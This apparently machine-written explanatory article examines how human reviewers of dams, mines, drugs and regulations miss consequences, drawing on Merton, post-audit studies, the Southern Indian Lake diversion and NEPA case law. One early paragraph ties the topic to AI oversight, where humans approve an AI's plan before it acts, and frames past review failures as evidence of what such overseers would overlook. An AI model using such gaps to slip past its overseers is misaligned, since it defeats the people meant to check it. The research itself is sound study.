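# Unanticipated consequences in human review of policies and projects

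## What is an unanticipated consequence, and what does it mean for a reviewer to miss one?

Many governments require experts to examine the likely effects of a dam, a medicine or a major regulation before it can go ahead. A reviewer is a person or body that examines someone else's plan and can approve, amend or refuse it. The proponent is the party that made the plan and wants it approved. An unanticipated consequence is an effect, good or bad, that the people deciding did not foresee. Sociologists have written about such effects since the 1930s, and researchers in ecology, medicine and economics have since compared what reviewers expected from approved plans with what happened.

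Southern Indian Lake, in northern Manitoba, Canada, is an unusually well-documented case. In 1976 the electricity company Manitoba Hydro dammed the lake's natural outlet, raised the water by three metres and sent about three quarters of the Churchill River south to power stations on the Nelson River. *Raising the Level of a Subarctic Lake*, by the biologist John Lehman, describes two expert studies of the scheme done beforehand. A consulting firm hired by Manitoba Hydro reported in 1970 after almost no fieldwork, and a federal-provincial board reported in April 1975 after studying subjects ranging from soils and fisheries to archaeology.

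The board's lake scientists were right about a good deal, including how nutrients and algae would behave. They also forecast that the commercial catch, mostly lake whitefish, would fall by 13 per cent in the long run, or about 43 tonnes from an average of 334 tonnes a year. The catch eventually fell to a third of its old size. Whitefish had left the traditional grounds when the currents changed, and crews who tried other parts of the lake brought back darker fish with more parasitic cysts. In 1982 the lake lost its "export" grade and the value of the catch fell sharply. Neither group of experts had predicted the mercury contamination. The flooded soil was releasing mercury, which bacteria convert into a form that builds up in fish, and levels in pike and walleye, which eat other fish, passed the Canadian marketing limit of 0.5 parts per million.

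The 13 per cent figure described a distant steady state, and the scientists were less certain about the early years, so a decade of results is an imperfect test of it. They had also foreseen that fishing would take more effort and that marginal operators would leave. Still, the loss was about five times what they forecast. The scientists also had little power to act on a better forecast. According to a licence history from the Government of Manitoba, the province granted interim licences in December 1972 and May 1973, and Lehman notes that the design and construction schedule were fixed before the board's study began. The case is therefore better evidence about expert foresight than about what a reviewer with a veto would have done.

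Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed a similar safeguard, in which a capable AI describes its plan and human operators approve the plan before the AI acts. Alignment researchers care about cases like this because past expert reviews of other people's plans give some idea of what those operators would overlook.

### Merton's five sources of failed anticipation

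The American sociologist Robert K. Merton defined the subject's main terms in 1936 in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He used "purposive action" to mean conduct that involves a motive and a choice between alternatives. Strictly speaking, a consequence of an action is anything that would not have happened without it. Merton thought formally organised action was more promising to study than unorganised action, because organisations usually state their purpose and procedure. Reviewed plans suit this approach well, because the proponent's aim and the reviewers' expectations are both written down. Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are undesirable, and the economist Albert Hirschman later collected cases in which they were helpful.

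Merton's first explanation for why people fail to foresee consequences was ignorance. This includes facts that somebody neglected to look up, but also knowledge that does not exist yet or would take more time or money to acquire than the decision-makers can spare. Some outcomes also depend on so many interacting circumstances that nobody could work them out. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists this last problem, complexity, as a separate source of unanticipated consequences.

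The painkiller diclofenac is one example. Regulators in South Asia first licensed it for animals in 1993, and farmers came to use it widely on cattle. Vultures that fed on the carcasses of treated animals died of kidney failure within days. By 2007 India had about one white-rumped vulture for every thousand it had in the early 1990s. People had relied on vultures to clear away dead livestock, and *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2022) examines how the collapse affected them. Sanyal, in *The Economist*, gives the study's estimate as more than 500,000 human deaths between 2000 and 2005, with feral dogs and rabies among the suspected routes. The vulture deaths are not in doubt, but the estimate of human deaths comes from comparing districts whose habitat suited vultures with districts whose habitat did not, before and after the collapse, so it depends on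 nothing else having made death rates in the two groups diverge at the same time.

Error, in Merton's sense, is bad reasoning from what one does know. A common form is assuming, out of habit, that what held in earlier cases will hold in this one. At Southern Indian Lake, the consultants of 1970 assumed that damage would grow in proportion to the rise in the water, so a three-metre rise would do much less damage than a ten-metre rise. Severe erosion began as soon as the water rose above its natural range and reached frozen ground behind the shore. Lehman reports that a higher lake would have been only slightly worse. Both groups of experts also relied on studies of reservoirs in temperate and tropical regions. That looks like error, though one could equally call it ignorance, since nobody had studied a northern reservoir with similar shores.

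Merton called the next source the "imperious immediacy of interest": someone wants the intended result so badly that they do not consider other results. In the 1960s, Manitoba Hydro originally proposed raising the lake by ten metres. The company chose that height to get the most electricity, without regard for environmental effects and without even thoroughly studying whether storing so much water was worth the cost.

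Basic values can have the same effect. A person who believes that duty or morality requires an act may regard its further consequences as irrelevant. Many American campaigners for national Prohibition, which took effect in 1920, saw the drink trade as a moral evil, and on that view the side effects of abolishing it had little bearing on whether to do so. Bootlegging gangs then grew rich. Opponents of Prohibition did predict smuggling, so the example is imperfect, but it illustrates how a value can keep supporters from looking for effects that others can see. The Science History Institute's *Poison Pill* traces the vulture collapse in part to India's reverence for cows. That example fits less well because the value helped to cause the harm, whereas Merton had in mind a value that discourages people from looking for harm.

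Finally, a prediction can change what it predicts. Merton pointed out that people respond to public forecasts about human affairs, whereas a forecast of a comet's return doesn't affect its orbit. His example was Marx, whose prediction of growing misery among workers helped to spur the labour movement that made the prediction fail. Project review is partly meant to have this effect. The 1970 study warned that raising Southern Indian Lake by ten metres might do too much damage, and Manitoba Hydro, which also wanted to avoid the cost of extra dams, settled on three metres. The forecast for the ten-metre plan was never tested. Anyone who later judges reviewers by finished projects will therefore miss warnings that led to a change of plan.

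These five can overlap. Manitoba Hydro's interest in electricity, the consultants' assumption about proportional harm and limited knowledge about mercury all contributed to the same outcome at one lake. Merton's list is useful for asking what went wrong in a particular case, but it would be hard to sort a large number of cases consistently under its five headings.

### Unintended is not the same as unanticipated

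Writers now largely use "unintended consequences" instead of Merton's term, "unanticipated consequences". The political scientist Frank de Zwart traced this change in 2015, when a Google Scholar search gave 110,000 results for the newer term and 15,100 for Merton's. Most writers treat the two as synonyms. De Zwart partly blamed Merton, who used them interchangeably in later work on "latent functions", the effects of a custom that the people practising it neither intend nor recognise.

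An unintended consequence is an effect that was not the aim of the plan. Nobody can aim at a result they do not expect, so every unanticipated effect is also unintended. But an unintended effect can be anticipated. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend the patient's nausea, but knows it is likely and judges the treatment worth it. De Zwart called such effects "permitted outcomes" and argued that the loose use of "unintended" had obscured them.

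His most striking example is China's one-child policy. Families who wanted a son and could have only one child turned to sex selection, and by 2010 official statistics showed 118 boys born for every 100 girls. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that officials had foreseen the problem. They kept the policy and barred scholars from studying the sex ratio. Scholars still commonly describe the imbalance as an unintended consequence, and one economist whom de Zwart cites calls it "unintended" in the body of a paper but "unanticipated" in its conclusion. De Zwart also recalled Daniel Ellsberg's research on the Vietnam War, which showed that civilian and military advisers had told American presidents in detail where their decisions would lead. In the popular account, the presidents stumbled into a quagmire one small step at a time.

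De Zwart thought the confusion persists because it suits everyone involved. An analyst who uncovers something unforeseen has made a discovery, and an official who "did not foresee" a harm avoids an argument about whether they chose it.

One obvious objection is that any controversial plan attracts predictions of all kinds of trouble, so afterwards somebody can always point to the one that came true. The people deciding may not have believed that warning, or had any good reason to pick it out from the wrong ones. De Zwart accepted that one has to check case by case what officials expected. His examples show that permitted outcomes occur and are sometimes very large, but not how common they are.

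The distinction matters a great deal when counting failures. A researcher who counts every harmful side effect as a failure of foresight will include harms that reviewers described accurately and a minister then accepted. The remedies differ too, since better models and wider consultation may help reviewers who missed an effect but do nothing about one that everyone foresaw.

### Four kinds of miss

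People who say that a review "missed" something may mean any of four things.

An omitted effect appears nowhere in the review. Mercury at Southern Indian Lake was one.

A misjudged effect is one that the reviewers named but whose size, likelihood or timing they got wrong. The whitefish catch and the shoreline erosion are both examples. Everyone expected the shoreline to erode, but nobody expected lake water to melt the permafrost and drive the shore back by up to 12 metres a year.

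A discounted effect is one that somebody foresaw and the decision-makers accepted, doubted or overruled. A real example, also in Manitoba, is the Grand Rapids dam, built on the Saskatchewan River in the 1960s. In September 2026 Canada's Federal Court ordered the federal government to pay the Opaskwayak Cree Nation 27 million Canadian dollars over the dam. The judge ruled that the government had known the project would hurt the community's way of life (Buffie, 2026, *Federal Court awards OCN $27M, 62 years after construction of hydro dam*). A better forecast would not have prevented the breach, which was approving the expropriation of reserve land without securing mitigation or compensation, according to Singh (2026, *Federal Court awards First Nation $27M over Grand Rapids dam expropriation*).

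An out-of-scope effect is one that the reviewers' legal or official remit did not cover. Reviewers may know all about such an effect and still have no way to include it in their review.

A hypothetical dam illustrates the sorting. A power company proposes the dam, an environment ministry reviews it under a law that covers the dam, the reservoir and the river below, and the minister approves it. Twenty years later, researchers find five effects that were not part of the dam's purpose.

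| Effect | What the review contained | What happened | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt in village wells | Nothing | Groundwater rose through an old lakebed and carried salt into the wells | Omitted |
| Wintering ducks | Nothing | A rare species of duck settled on the reservoir | Omitted, and welcome |
| Silt | A forecast that the reservoir would lose half its capacity in 100 years | Surveys now point to 35 years | Misjudged |
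| Sturgeon | A biologist's warning that sturgeon would not use the fish ladder, and the minister's judgement that the electricity was worth the loss | Sturgeon vanished upstream | Discounted |
| A smelter's pollution | Nothing, because the law did not cover industries that buy the power | Cheap electricity attracted a smelter, which polluted a nearby valley | Out-of-scope |

A paper on the dam's "unintended consequences" would list all five effects. Reviewers failed to foresee three effects within their remit, of which one was beneficial and two, the salt and the silt, were harmful. The miss rate is the share of approved plans that later prove to have a major effect the review omitted or badly misjudged. It counts plans, not effects, so this dam would count as one miss even if the reviewers had overlooked ten such effects.

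In real reviews, whether an effect was missed depends largely on how specific a prediction has to be to count as naming it. A warning of "changes in water quality" arguably covers mercury, salt, silt and almost any other water problem, so the reviewers could claim they omitted nothing. Researchers also have to decide what makes an effect major and how wrong a forecast must be to count as a bad misjudgment. Two researchers with different thresholds could read the same files and report quite different miss rates.

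Whether a reviewer omitted a consequence or it was out of scope depends on the reviewer's instructions, so one cannot tell from the review alone. In the diclofenac case, if the licensing rules required regulators to consider only whether the drug was safe for cattle and for people who consumed their milk or meat, the vulture deaths were out of scope and the fault is in the rules. If the rules also covered wildlife, the regulators omitted the deaths and the fault is in their search.

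Misjudged and discounted effects overlap when decision-makers hear a warning and don't believe it. Suppose the minister had overruled the biologist and approved the hypothetical dam because the ministry's own staff expected most sturgeon to climb the fish ladder, and the staff were wrong. It is sensible to record both that the reviewers misjudged the effect and that someone they overruled had foreseen it, because a single label would omit the fact that a correct forecast was available.

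An effect can also change kind over time. In the early 1970s scientists had barely begun to notice mercury in the fish of new reservoirs, and the papers that Lehman cites on it start in 1975. Even so, the scientists who had worked on Southern Indian Lake blamed themselves afterwards, because they had already had some of the relevant information. Today Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public electricity company, describes raised mercury in fish as a known result of filling a reservoir and says it lasts between 10 and 35 years. Mercury in fish came up when Canadian authorities assessed a later project in Quebec's James Bay territory, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada, the federal fisheries department. A reviewer who left it out now would have much less excuse than one in the early 1970s.

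Southern Indian Lake has gone through the same change. In its *South Indian Lake Statement of Hydro Impacts* (2023), the O-Pipon-Na-Piwin Cree Nation protested that the province's final licence of May 2021 required no change in how Manitoba Hydro ran the diversion and dropped an earlier condition that the company fully mitigate certain impacts. This is one party's account of a long dispute, but after almost fifty years of visible erosion, nobody could call the damage unforeseen. The 50-year licence expired on 1 September 2026, as Braun notes in *Time to revamp Hydro's water licence* (2026). If the province renews it on the old terms, the continuing harm will be a discounted effect.

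### Who writes the review and who decides

Three systems of review have left enough paperwork for researchers to check. They differ in who does the writing.

An environmental assessment is a study of what a proposed project would do to its surroundings, carried out before the authorities grant permission. In many countries the proponent, or consultants it pays, write the main document, and a ministry or an appointed panel examines it. In the United States the federal agency responsible for the decision also prepares the environmental impact statement, often with a contractor's help. Canadian departments have worked in a similar way. For one project, Fisheries and Oceans Canada prepared the report in consultation with five other federal bodies and then determined that the project, "as defined in the scope of the assessment", was unlikely to have significant adverse effects. Readers can easily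 miss that this qualification excludes effects outside the scope.

Most assessments concern projects much smaller than a river diversion. Indigenous Services Canada's *Whitefish River First Nation* (2026), for example, covers a waste transfer station and the closure of a landfill. The department considered Indigenous rights, local knowledge, public comments and feasible mitigation, such as spraying water to keep down dust, and concluded that significant harm was unlikely. A miss rate will depend heavily on whether researchers include thousands of projects like that one or only the large ones. A finding of serious harm also doesn't necessarily stop a project. In the United States, the law requires agencies to consider environmental effects but lets them approve a damaging project once they have done so.

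Drug approval is a regulator's decision that a company may sell a medicine for a stated use. The company designs and pays for the laboratory work and human trials, and writes the application. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), staff physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists review the data, sometimes with advice from an outside committee, and the agency decides. The FDA can approve a drug despite known side effects, which its staff weigh against the benefits and which the label lists. A side effect on the label is a discounted effect, in the mild sense that the regulator knew of it and accepted it. A heart risk that no trial had detected would be an omitted effect.

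A regulatory impact analysis is a government's estimate, made before it issues a rule, of the rule's costs and benefits. In the United States, the agency that wants the rule writes the analysis, usually comparing the rule with some alternatives and with doing nothing. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a small office within the White House budget office, reviews the most important rules and can send them back. The agency then issues the rule under its own legal authority. The proponent and the reviewer are therefore different parts of the government that answer to the same president.

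In each system, much of what the reviewer knows about the plan comes from the party that wants it approved, but the kind of information differs a lot. Drug reviewers get controlled experiments on the product they are judging. Environmental reviewers get a description of one site, where almost anything could turn out to matter, and analogies with other sites. Reviewers of regulations get totals of costs and benefits that depend on how firms and households will respond. Environmental review probably omits more consequences, and regulatory analysis probably misjudges the size of more of them, but this is a guess until someone checks the files.

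### Causes and examples, but no rates

Sociologists did not check them. Mica reviewed how later writers had used Merton's list and found that some accepted it, some extended it or absorbed it into their own schemes, and others changed its subject or replaced it with another author's. These writers seldom referred to one another, so even their refinements did not accumulate. None of this work was designed to find out how often foresight fails. Merton and his successors chose their examples because something surprising had happened. They left out cases such as dams that behaved as expected, and a failure rate cannot be calculated without those cases.

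Measuring how often reviewers miss consequences requires a post-audit, a study that compares the predictions in a review with what happened. The researcher has to choose plans without regard to how they turned out, or failures will be overrepresented. Someone must also have measured conditions before the work began, as scientists did at Southern Indian Lake. When Hecky and colleagues, who included some of the original forecasters, assessed that work in 1984, they valued their fieldwork mainly for this baseline. They conceded that the 1970 desk study had been nearly as good at forecasting.

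The predictions also have to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Hecky and colleagues found that even their correct forecasts were often qualitative predictions that something would rise, decline or suffer for a while. The cost-benefit calculations that drove the project could not include such statements, which are almost as little use to an auditor. The forecast of a 10 per cent fall in the lake's biological production was so unusual that the board's summary report cited it repeatedly as its one hard number.

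## How well do environmental assessments predict what approved projects do?

Since at least the 1980s, researchers have done post-audits of environmental assessments, comparing forecasts with what happened, for mines, artificial waterways and a range of building projects. In several of these studies, most of the forecasts researchers could check were about right. But they often couldn't check every forecast, and checking forecasts does little to uncover effects that nobody forecast. Evidence about those effects comes mostly from studies in which researchers start with what happened to a river or its fish and then check whether anyone had expected it.

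### How researchers score a prediction

In a post-audit, a researcher first lists every prediction in the impact statement, the main document of an environmental assessment. A company's promise to replant a hillside is not a prediction, although it is also worth checking. Bailey, Hobbs and Saunders (1992), in *Environmental auditing*, ran separate audits of artificial waterways in Western Australia, one to see whether developers had met the conditions that the authorities set and another to see whether the predictions had come true.

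When a forecast depends on a promised measure that isn't fully carried out, it can be hard to decide whether the forecasters or the authorities were at fault. *Dams and Development*, the final report of the World Commission on Dams, contains two examples. Consultants expected the reservoir behind the Aslantas dam in Turkey to produce 580 tonnes of fish a year, but it produced 86 to 125 tonnes a year between 1987 and 1995. At Pak Mun in Thailand, fish production was a tenth of the forecast. Both forecasts relied partly on a programme to stock the reservoir with fish, which nobody carried out in full.

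The researcher then needs measurements from before and after the work, and some reason to think the project caused the difference. Scientists had measured the carbon dioxide and methane coming off the Tucuruí reservoir in Brazil, but the commission still couldn't work out the dam's net effect on the climate because nobody knew how much gas the valley would have released or absorbed without the dam. The comparison is also unfair if the project changed after the forecast. Lehman considered Southern Indian Lake a legitimate test partly because Manitoba Hydro ran the diversion roughly as the forecasters had assumed.

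Some predictions for that lake are easy to score. The lake scientists said the water would not separate into warm and cold layers in summer, and it didn't. Both studies done beforehand predicted that northern pike would benefit from the extra habitat, but pike survival and growth did not improve. The forecast that walleye and whitefish would have some short-term trouble spawning and then recover is harder to score, because an auditor would have to decide how many bad years count as short-term.

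Even a numerical forecast needs a rule for how close the outcome must be to count as correct. Taken literally, a forecast of a 10 per cent fall with no margin of error is almost certain to be wrong. EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, notes that assessment reports tend not to state how uncertain their predictions are.

### Results from Britain, the United States and Australia

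The most useful numbers come from *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), a British study of 28 projects that had received planning permission. The researchers extracted 865 predictions from the projects' impact statements and tried to check them through site visits, interviews and documents. They were able to audit 488, and rated 383 of these (about 79 per cent) "accurate" or "nearly accurate" and the rest inaccurate.

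That rate leaves out the 377 predictions that they could not audit. The share of all 865 predictions that were accurate could be anywhere from 44 per cent (383), if all of the unaudited ones were wrong, to 88 per cent (760), if all of them were right. Neither extreme is likely. The share would be below half only if fewer than 50 of the 377 were right, which would mean the unaudited predictions were wrong about four times as often as the audited ones. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that most of the predictions were about right.

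The evidence for 79 per cent in particular is weaker, because that figure assumes the unchecked predictions resembled the checked ones. The main obstacles to checking were missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and timing. An effect due in thirty years is hard to audit after five, and it is probably also harder to forecast. A vague prediction, such as that a road "may affect" local wildlife, may be neither accurate nor inaccurate, but the range from 44 to 88 per cent treats it as one or the other.

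An American post-audit published in 1987 covered 239 forecasts from a representative cross-section of 29 impact statements. Relatively few forecasts were inaccurate, but only 30 per cent of the impacts were close to their forecasts without any qualification. Almost as many forecasts were rated accurate mainly because they were so vague.

The British researchers would have classed many of those as impossible to audit, and this choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose a statement makes ten predictions, of which three are precise and right, three are too vague to be proved wrong, and four are precise and wrong. Counting the vague predictions as accurate gives a score of six out of ten (60%), while discarding them gives three out of seven (43%).

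The Australian researcher R. C. Buckley published an audit in 1991. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments*, Buckley reviewed 181 Australian impact statements and found that their predictions were less than 50 per cent accurate. This lower figure is an average of how close the predictions came to the outcome, whereas the British figure is the share of predictions that were close enough to pass, so the same set of forecasts could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

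Bailey and colleagues found the accuracy of predictions for the Western Australian waterways encouraging, but they could not follow up many of the predictions because monitoring data were lacking. Writers in this field constantly complain about this lack. Joanne Treweek, who writes on ecological assessment, thought that the neglect of monitoring after approval had greatly slowed the development of better prediction methods.

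### Mines that polluted more and earned less

An average accuracy score does not show whether the errors tend to favour the project. Two studies of mines suggest that they sometimes do.

*Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) compared forecasts with outcomes at American metal mines. Mining exposes rock to air and rain, which can make it release acid and toxic metals, so an impact statement for such a mine normally discusses water pollution and how the company will prevent it. The researchers knew of no earlier systematic comparison of this kind anywhere. They found no single archive of impact statements, and some states kept their water records only as disorganised paper files.

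In a conference summary of the work, Maest and Kuipers reported that they had identified 183 major mines that had operated since 1975, of which 137 had needed a federal environmental review. They obtained documents for 71 of these and compared predicted with actual water quality at 25. At 19 of the 25 (76 per cent), mining had raised pollutants in surface water or groundwater above permitted levels. Measures meant to prevent pollution had failed at 16 mines, and in most cases the impact statement had overestimated how well such measures would work. Problems were more frequent at the 15 mines that were close to water and had rock with a moderate or high potential to release acid or contaminants.

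These are mostly misjudged effects. The people who wrote the statements knew that mines can pollute water, but they trusted the safeguards too much. The 76 per cent figure doesn't measure how often predictions failed, because some of the breaches may have been small and an impact statement could in principle have predicted one. The researchers chose the 25 mines partly because the data were easy to get, though they say the mines resembled the other 46 in their main characteristics. Earthworks, a group that campaigns against destructive mining, supported the study, and federal officials and industry consultants commented on drafts.

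The other study, *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023), examined the predicted benefits of three coal mines in British Columbia, Canada, all in habitat critical for endangered caribou. Decision-makers often justify harm to a species by pointing to benefits such as the jobs and tax revenue predicted in the mines' impact statements. The study compared these predictions with public documents, including the companies' financial reports, and found that only 59 per cent of the predicted employment and 34 per cent of the predicted corporate tax revenue materialised.

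Three mines are too few to say much about coal mines in general, and tax revenue from mining depends heavily on the price of coal. But a reviewer who describes the harm to the caribou perfectly can still approve a bad project if its benefits are exaggerated.

The World Commission on Dams found that large irrigation dams typically fell short of their physical targets and failed to recover their costs. Large hydroelectric dams came closer to their targets but still tended to produce less power than planned. The commission thought the targets for multipurpose dams had often been too optimistic.

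All of these errors make a project look better than it was, as one would expect when the proponent writes or pays for the forecast. However, none of the samples was random, and researchers may be more inclined to audit forecasts they already distrust. It is reasonable to expect some bias towards approval in a typical impact statement, but not necessarily as much as in British Columbia.

### Why a good score can hide an omission

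If an impact statement makes 20 predictions and 18 come true, its score is 90 per cent, no matter how many effects it failed to mention. To measure omissions, a researcher needs a list of the project's actual effects and must calculate what share of them someone had predicted.

Nobody can list all of a project's effects. An auditor checking a prediction about noise knows to look for noise records, but can't learn from an impact statement where to look for an unanticipated effect. If the monitoring programme also measures only the effects that the statement predicted, there may be no data on the others.

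Some researchers have started from what was observed and checked whether the impact statement had predicted it. Read (1994), in *A Retrospective View of the Quality of the Fauna Component*, compared the statement for Olympic Dam, a mine in South Australia, with ten years of wildlife monitoring. The statement had confirmed or predicted the presence of more than 95 per cent of the amphibian, reptile and bird species later recorded there. It did less well with mammals, because several desert species are sparse and multiply only in occasional bursts. This comparison tests for omissions, and the statement passed. But it covers only which animals live at the site. Much of that information was available in existing literature, and it is harder to predict what a mine will do to those animals.

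Lehman lists several changes at Southern Indian Lake, besides the mercury, that nobody had expected. The lake became colder on average, partly because it was deeper and had lost much of the river's flow. *Mysis relicta*, a once-rare crustacean, became common, while crustacean plankton as a whole declined. Very few projects are studied as closely as this one was. Scientists noticed these changes because the Canadian government had paid them to study the whole lake for about a decade, and they published 17 papers on it in 1984.

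The British auditors looked for surprises on their site visits and in their interviews, and found only six unpredicted impacts across 28 projects. They therefore found them at no more than 21 per cent of the projects, and some of the impacts may have been minor. In the American audit, unanticipated impacts were rarer than inaccurate forecasts. These results reflect well on the people who wrote the statements, but the figures are minimums, because a short visit is unlikely to reveal something like a slow change in a lake's plankton.

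### James Bay and the world's large dams

Construction of the first phase of the James Bay hydroelectric project, in northern Quebec, began in the early 1970s. Mercury later accumulated in fish in the new reservoirs and in rivers downstream, in a region where Cree people fished for food. *The Intrinsic Difficulty of Predicting Impacts* (Berkes, 1988) examines six cases of predicted and unpredicted effects on the Cree and Inuit, and its subjects include mercury, ice cover and caribou movements.

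The James Bay planners, like those at Southern Indian Lake, worked before much research existed on mercury in new reservoirs. The project's first phase also went ahead without a formal environmental assessment, which makes it an awkward case for judging reviewers. The mercury is evidence of what experts did not know at the time, rather than of a reviewer's oversight.

Berkes argued that such impacts are intrinsically difficult to predict because natural systems do not settle into an equilibrium that a project disturbs in a simple, mechanical way. Assessments based on step-by-step reasoning from cause to effect will therefore often be wrong. Berkes recommended focusing on parts of the system small enough to manage, and on monitoring people and nature together. If Berkes is right, more study before approval will help only up to a point. However, experts failed to name mercury because of a gap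 in their knowledge that they later filled, so it is not the best example of this difficulty.

The World Commission on Dams tried to measure such surprises by surveying 125 large dams. It was looking for broad patterns and did not claim that the survey was complete (Clarke 2000, *Cross check survey*). The dams were in 52 countries (Clarke 2000, *Anticipation, significance and response to ecosystem impacts of large dams*), and the commission had data on ecosystem effects for 87 of them. Nobody had anticipated almost 60 per cent of those effects before construction, which the commission blamed mostly on inadequate studies.

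The results differ a lot between older and newer dams:

| Period | Dams with data | Share of ecosystem effects that nobody anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1950 | 3 | 83.3% |
| 1950s | 8 | 79.1% |
| 1960s | 17 | 66.7% |
| 1970s | 30 | 61.4% |
| 1980s | 17 | 40.6% |
| 1990s | 12 | 35.7% |

The commission took the trend as confirmation that environmental assessment had improved matters. That is plausible, since many governments began to require assessments during this period and scientists learned a good deal about reservoirs. But at the time of the survey, dams from the 1990s were at most ten years old and dams from the 1950s were at least forty, so the older dams had had more time to produce unexpected effects. Some of the apparent improvement may disappear as the newer dams age. The table also has few dams at either end.

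The survey counted effects, so it does not give the share of dams with a major omission. The commission warned that people who anticipate an impact may still get its size or even its direction wrong, so some of the anticipated effects were presumably misjudged.

Reservoirs can also bring unexpected benefits. At Tucuruí, an unanticipated fishery developed in the reservoir, and the total catch from the reservoir and the river above and below it tripled to 4,700 tonnes a year, although the number of species fell and the catch downstream kept declining. At Kariba, on the Zambezi in southern Africa, forecasters estimated the catch of small-scale fishers but not that of the open-water commercial fishery, which proved more productive. An auditor who checked only the forecast would have missed the commercial fishery.

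A plan may also omit an effect that people knew about. Irrigation raises the water table and, without drainage, can leave soil waterlogged and salty. The commission found that proponents had often left drainage out of their plans although the need for it had been evident for some time. Drainage was hard to justify in the usual economic analysis because it costs money at the start and brings its main benefit only when the groundwater has risen close to the surface. A researcher who saw only the plan might record the effect as overlooked when the planners had discounted it.

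### Missed altogether or misjudged?

Practitioners have a more favourable view of their work than the dam survey supports. The Environment Institute of Australia and New Zealand acknowledges that few studies have checked the accuracy of predictions and that their results are mixed. But it considers that assessments rarely miss an impact altogether, and more commonly overestimate or underestimate it.

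This is the opinion of people who write assessments for a living, but the British and American audits support it. In the British study, inaccurate predictions outnumbered unpredicted impacts by more than 17 to 1. The mining studies also mostly concern effects that everyone had thought of.

Differences between kinds of project probably explain part of the disagreement. A large dam changes a whole river system, often one that scientists have barely studied, and its effects can take decades to appear. Many projects that need planning permission are much more like earlier ones, so their likely effects are well known. The dam survey also covers years when hardly anyone wrote impact statements. Even so, more than a third of the effects of the 1990s dams were unanticipated, which is hard to reconcile with the view that omissions are rare.

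The rest may depend on how specific a prediction must be to count as naming an effect. Given the same vague prediction, a lenient auditor will record a misjudged effect, while a strict one will record an omission.

The practitioners are probably right about routine projects but too optimistic about large projects in unfamiliar places. None of these studies gives a miss rate directly comparable with figures for drugs or regulations.

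### The law decides what counts as an omission

Reviewers can be at fault for leaving something out only if it was their job to consider it. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before deciding on them. The Supreme Court narrowed that duty on 29 May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*.

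In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (ELR, 2025), environmental groups and a Colorado county challenged the Surface Transportation Board's authorisation of a new 88-mile railway line in Utah's Uinta Basin. They argued that the Board, a federal agency, had not looked hard enough at the line's effects. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with one justice not taking part. *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA* (Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Board did not have to consider the effects of oil drilling at one end of the route or of oil refining at the other.

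One of the Court's reasons was that the drilling and refining were separate from the railway in time and place. Another was that judges should defer to agencies on how far a review extends and how detailed it is, provided the agency stays within a "broad zone of reasonableness", a phrase quoted in Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* reports that the Court also reaffirmed a 2004 ruling that an agency need not analyse effects it has no authority to prevent.

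The railway's opponents had raised the issue of oil, and the dispute was over whether the Board had to study it. If the line leads to more drilling that pollutes the basin, the pollution will be an out-of-scope effect. A researcher who audits the Board's review against its legal duties would not count it as a miss, though one who studies what the railway did to Utah might count it as a large one.

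The ruling also complicates comparisons over time. An agency required to consider fewer effects will omit fewer of them, even if it has become no better at foreseeing effects. Agencies may still look further than the law requires, but they now have considerable freedom to decide what their reviews cover.

American law has continued to move in this direction. Guillén (2026), in *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*, reported in June that the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed what it called "minor changes" to its own procedures, after several laws and the Supreme Court's ruling had narrowed environmental review. Farber (2026), in *What’s Left of NEPA?*, judged in October that the act had been "dramatically weakened" within three years.

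Congress then went further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate passed in November 2026. The bill aims to cut costs by speeding up infrastructure and energy projects, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects* (2026). Congress sent it to President Trump at the start of December (White House, *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades*, 2026). A substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), has sections on how agencies decide what level of review a project needs and on when opponents can go to court.

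In a memo opposing the bill, Bookbinder (2026) analysed the version from the end of October. On that reading, fewer projects would need a NEPA review, and a state or tribal review could replace the federal one without meeting any standard of adequacy. Opponents would have 150 days to sue instead of six years, but Bookbinder thought this mattered less than it seems, because people who have followed a review usually sue quickly anyway. Bookbinder objected mainly to a provision that would permanently fix the terms of a project's federal permits, so an agency that discovered an unforeseen harm after approval could not make the permit stricter.

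## How often do serious drug harms come to light only after approval?

After the FDA approves a drug, it can add a warning to the label, alert doctors or press the company to withdraw the product, and each step leaves a dated public record. Researchers can therefore take every drug approved in a given period and count how many later had safety problems. Auditors of mines, by contrast, could study only the projects whose files they could find.

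*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Of these, 183 were conventional drugs and 39 were biologics, which are made from living cells or organisms. The researchers looked for three kinds of postmarket safety event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new or expanded boxed warning (the most prominent warning on an American drug label), and an FDA safety communication alerting the public to a risk.

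They found 123 events over a median follow-up of 11.7 years: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. These affected 71 of the 222 drugs, or 32 per cent. Half of the affected drugs had their first event within 4.2 years of approval. After allowing for differences in how long the drugs had been on sale, the researchers estimated that 30.8 per cent had an event within ten years of approval (95 per cent confidence interval 25.1 to 37.5).

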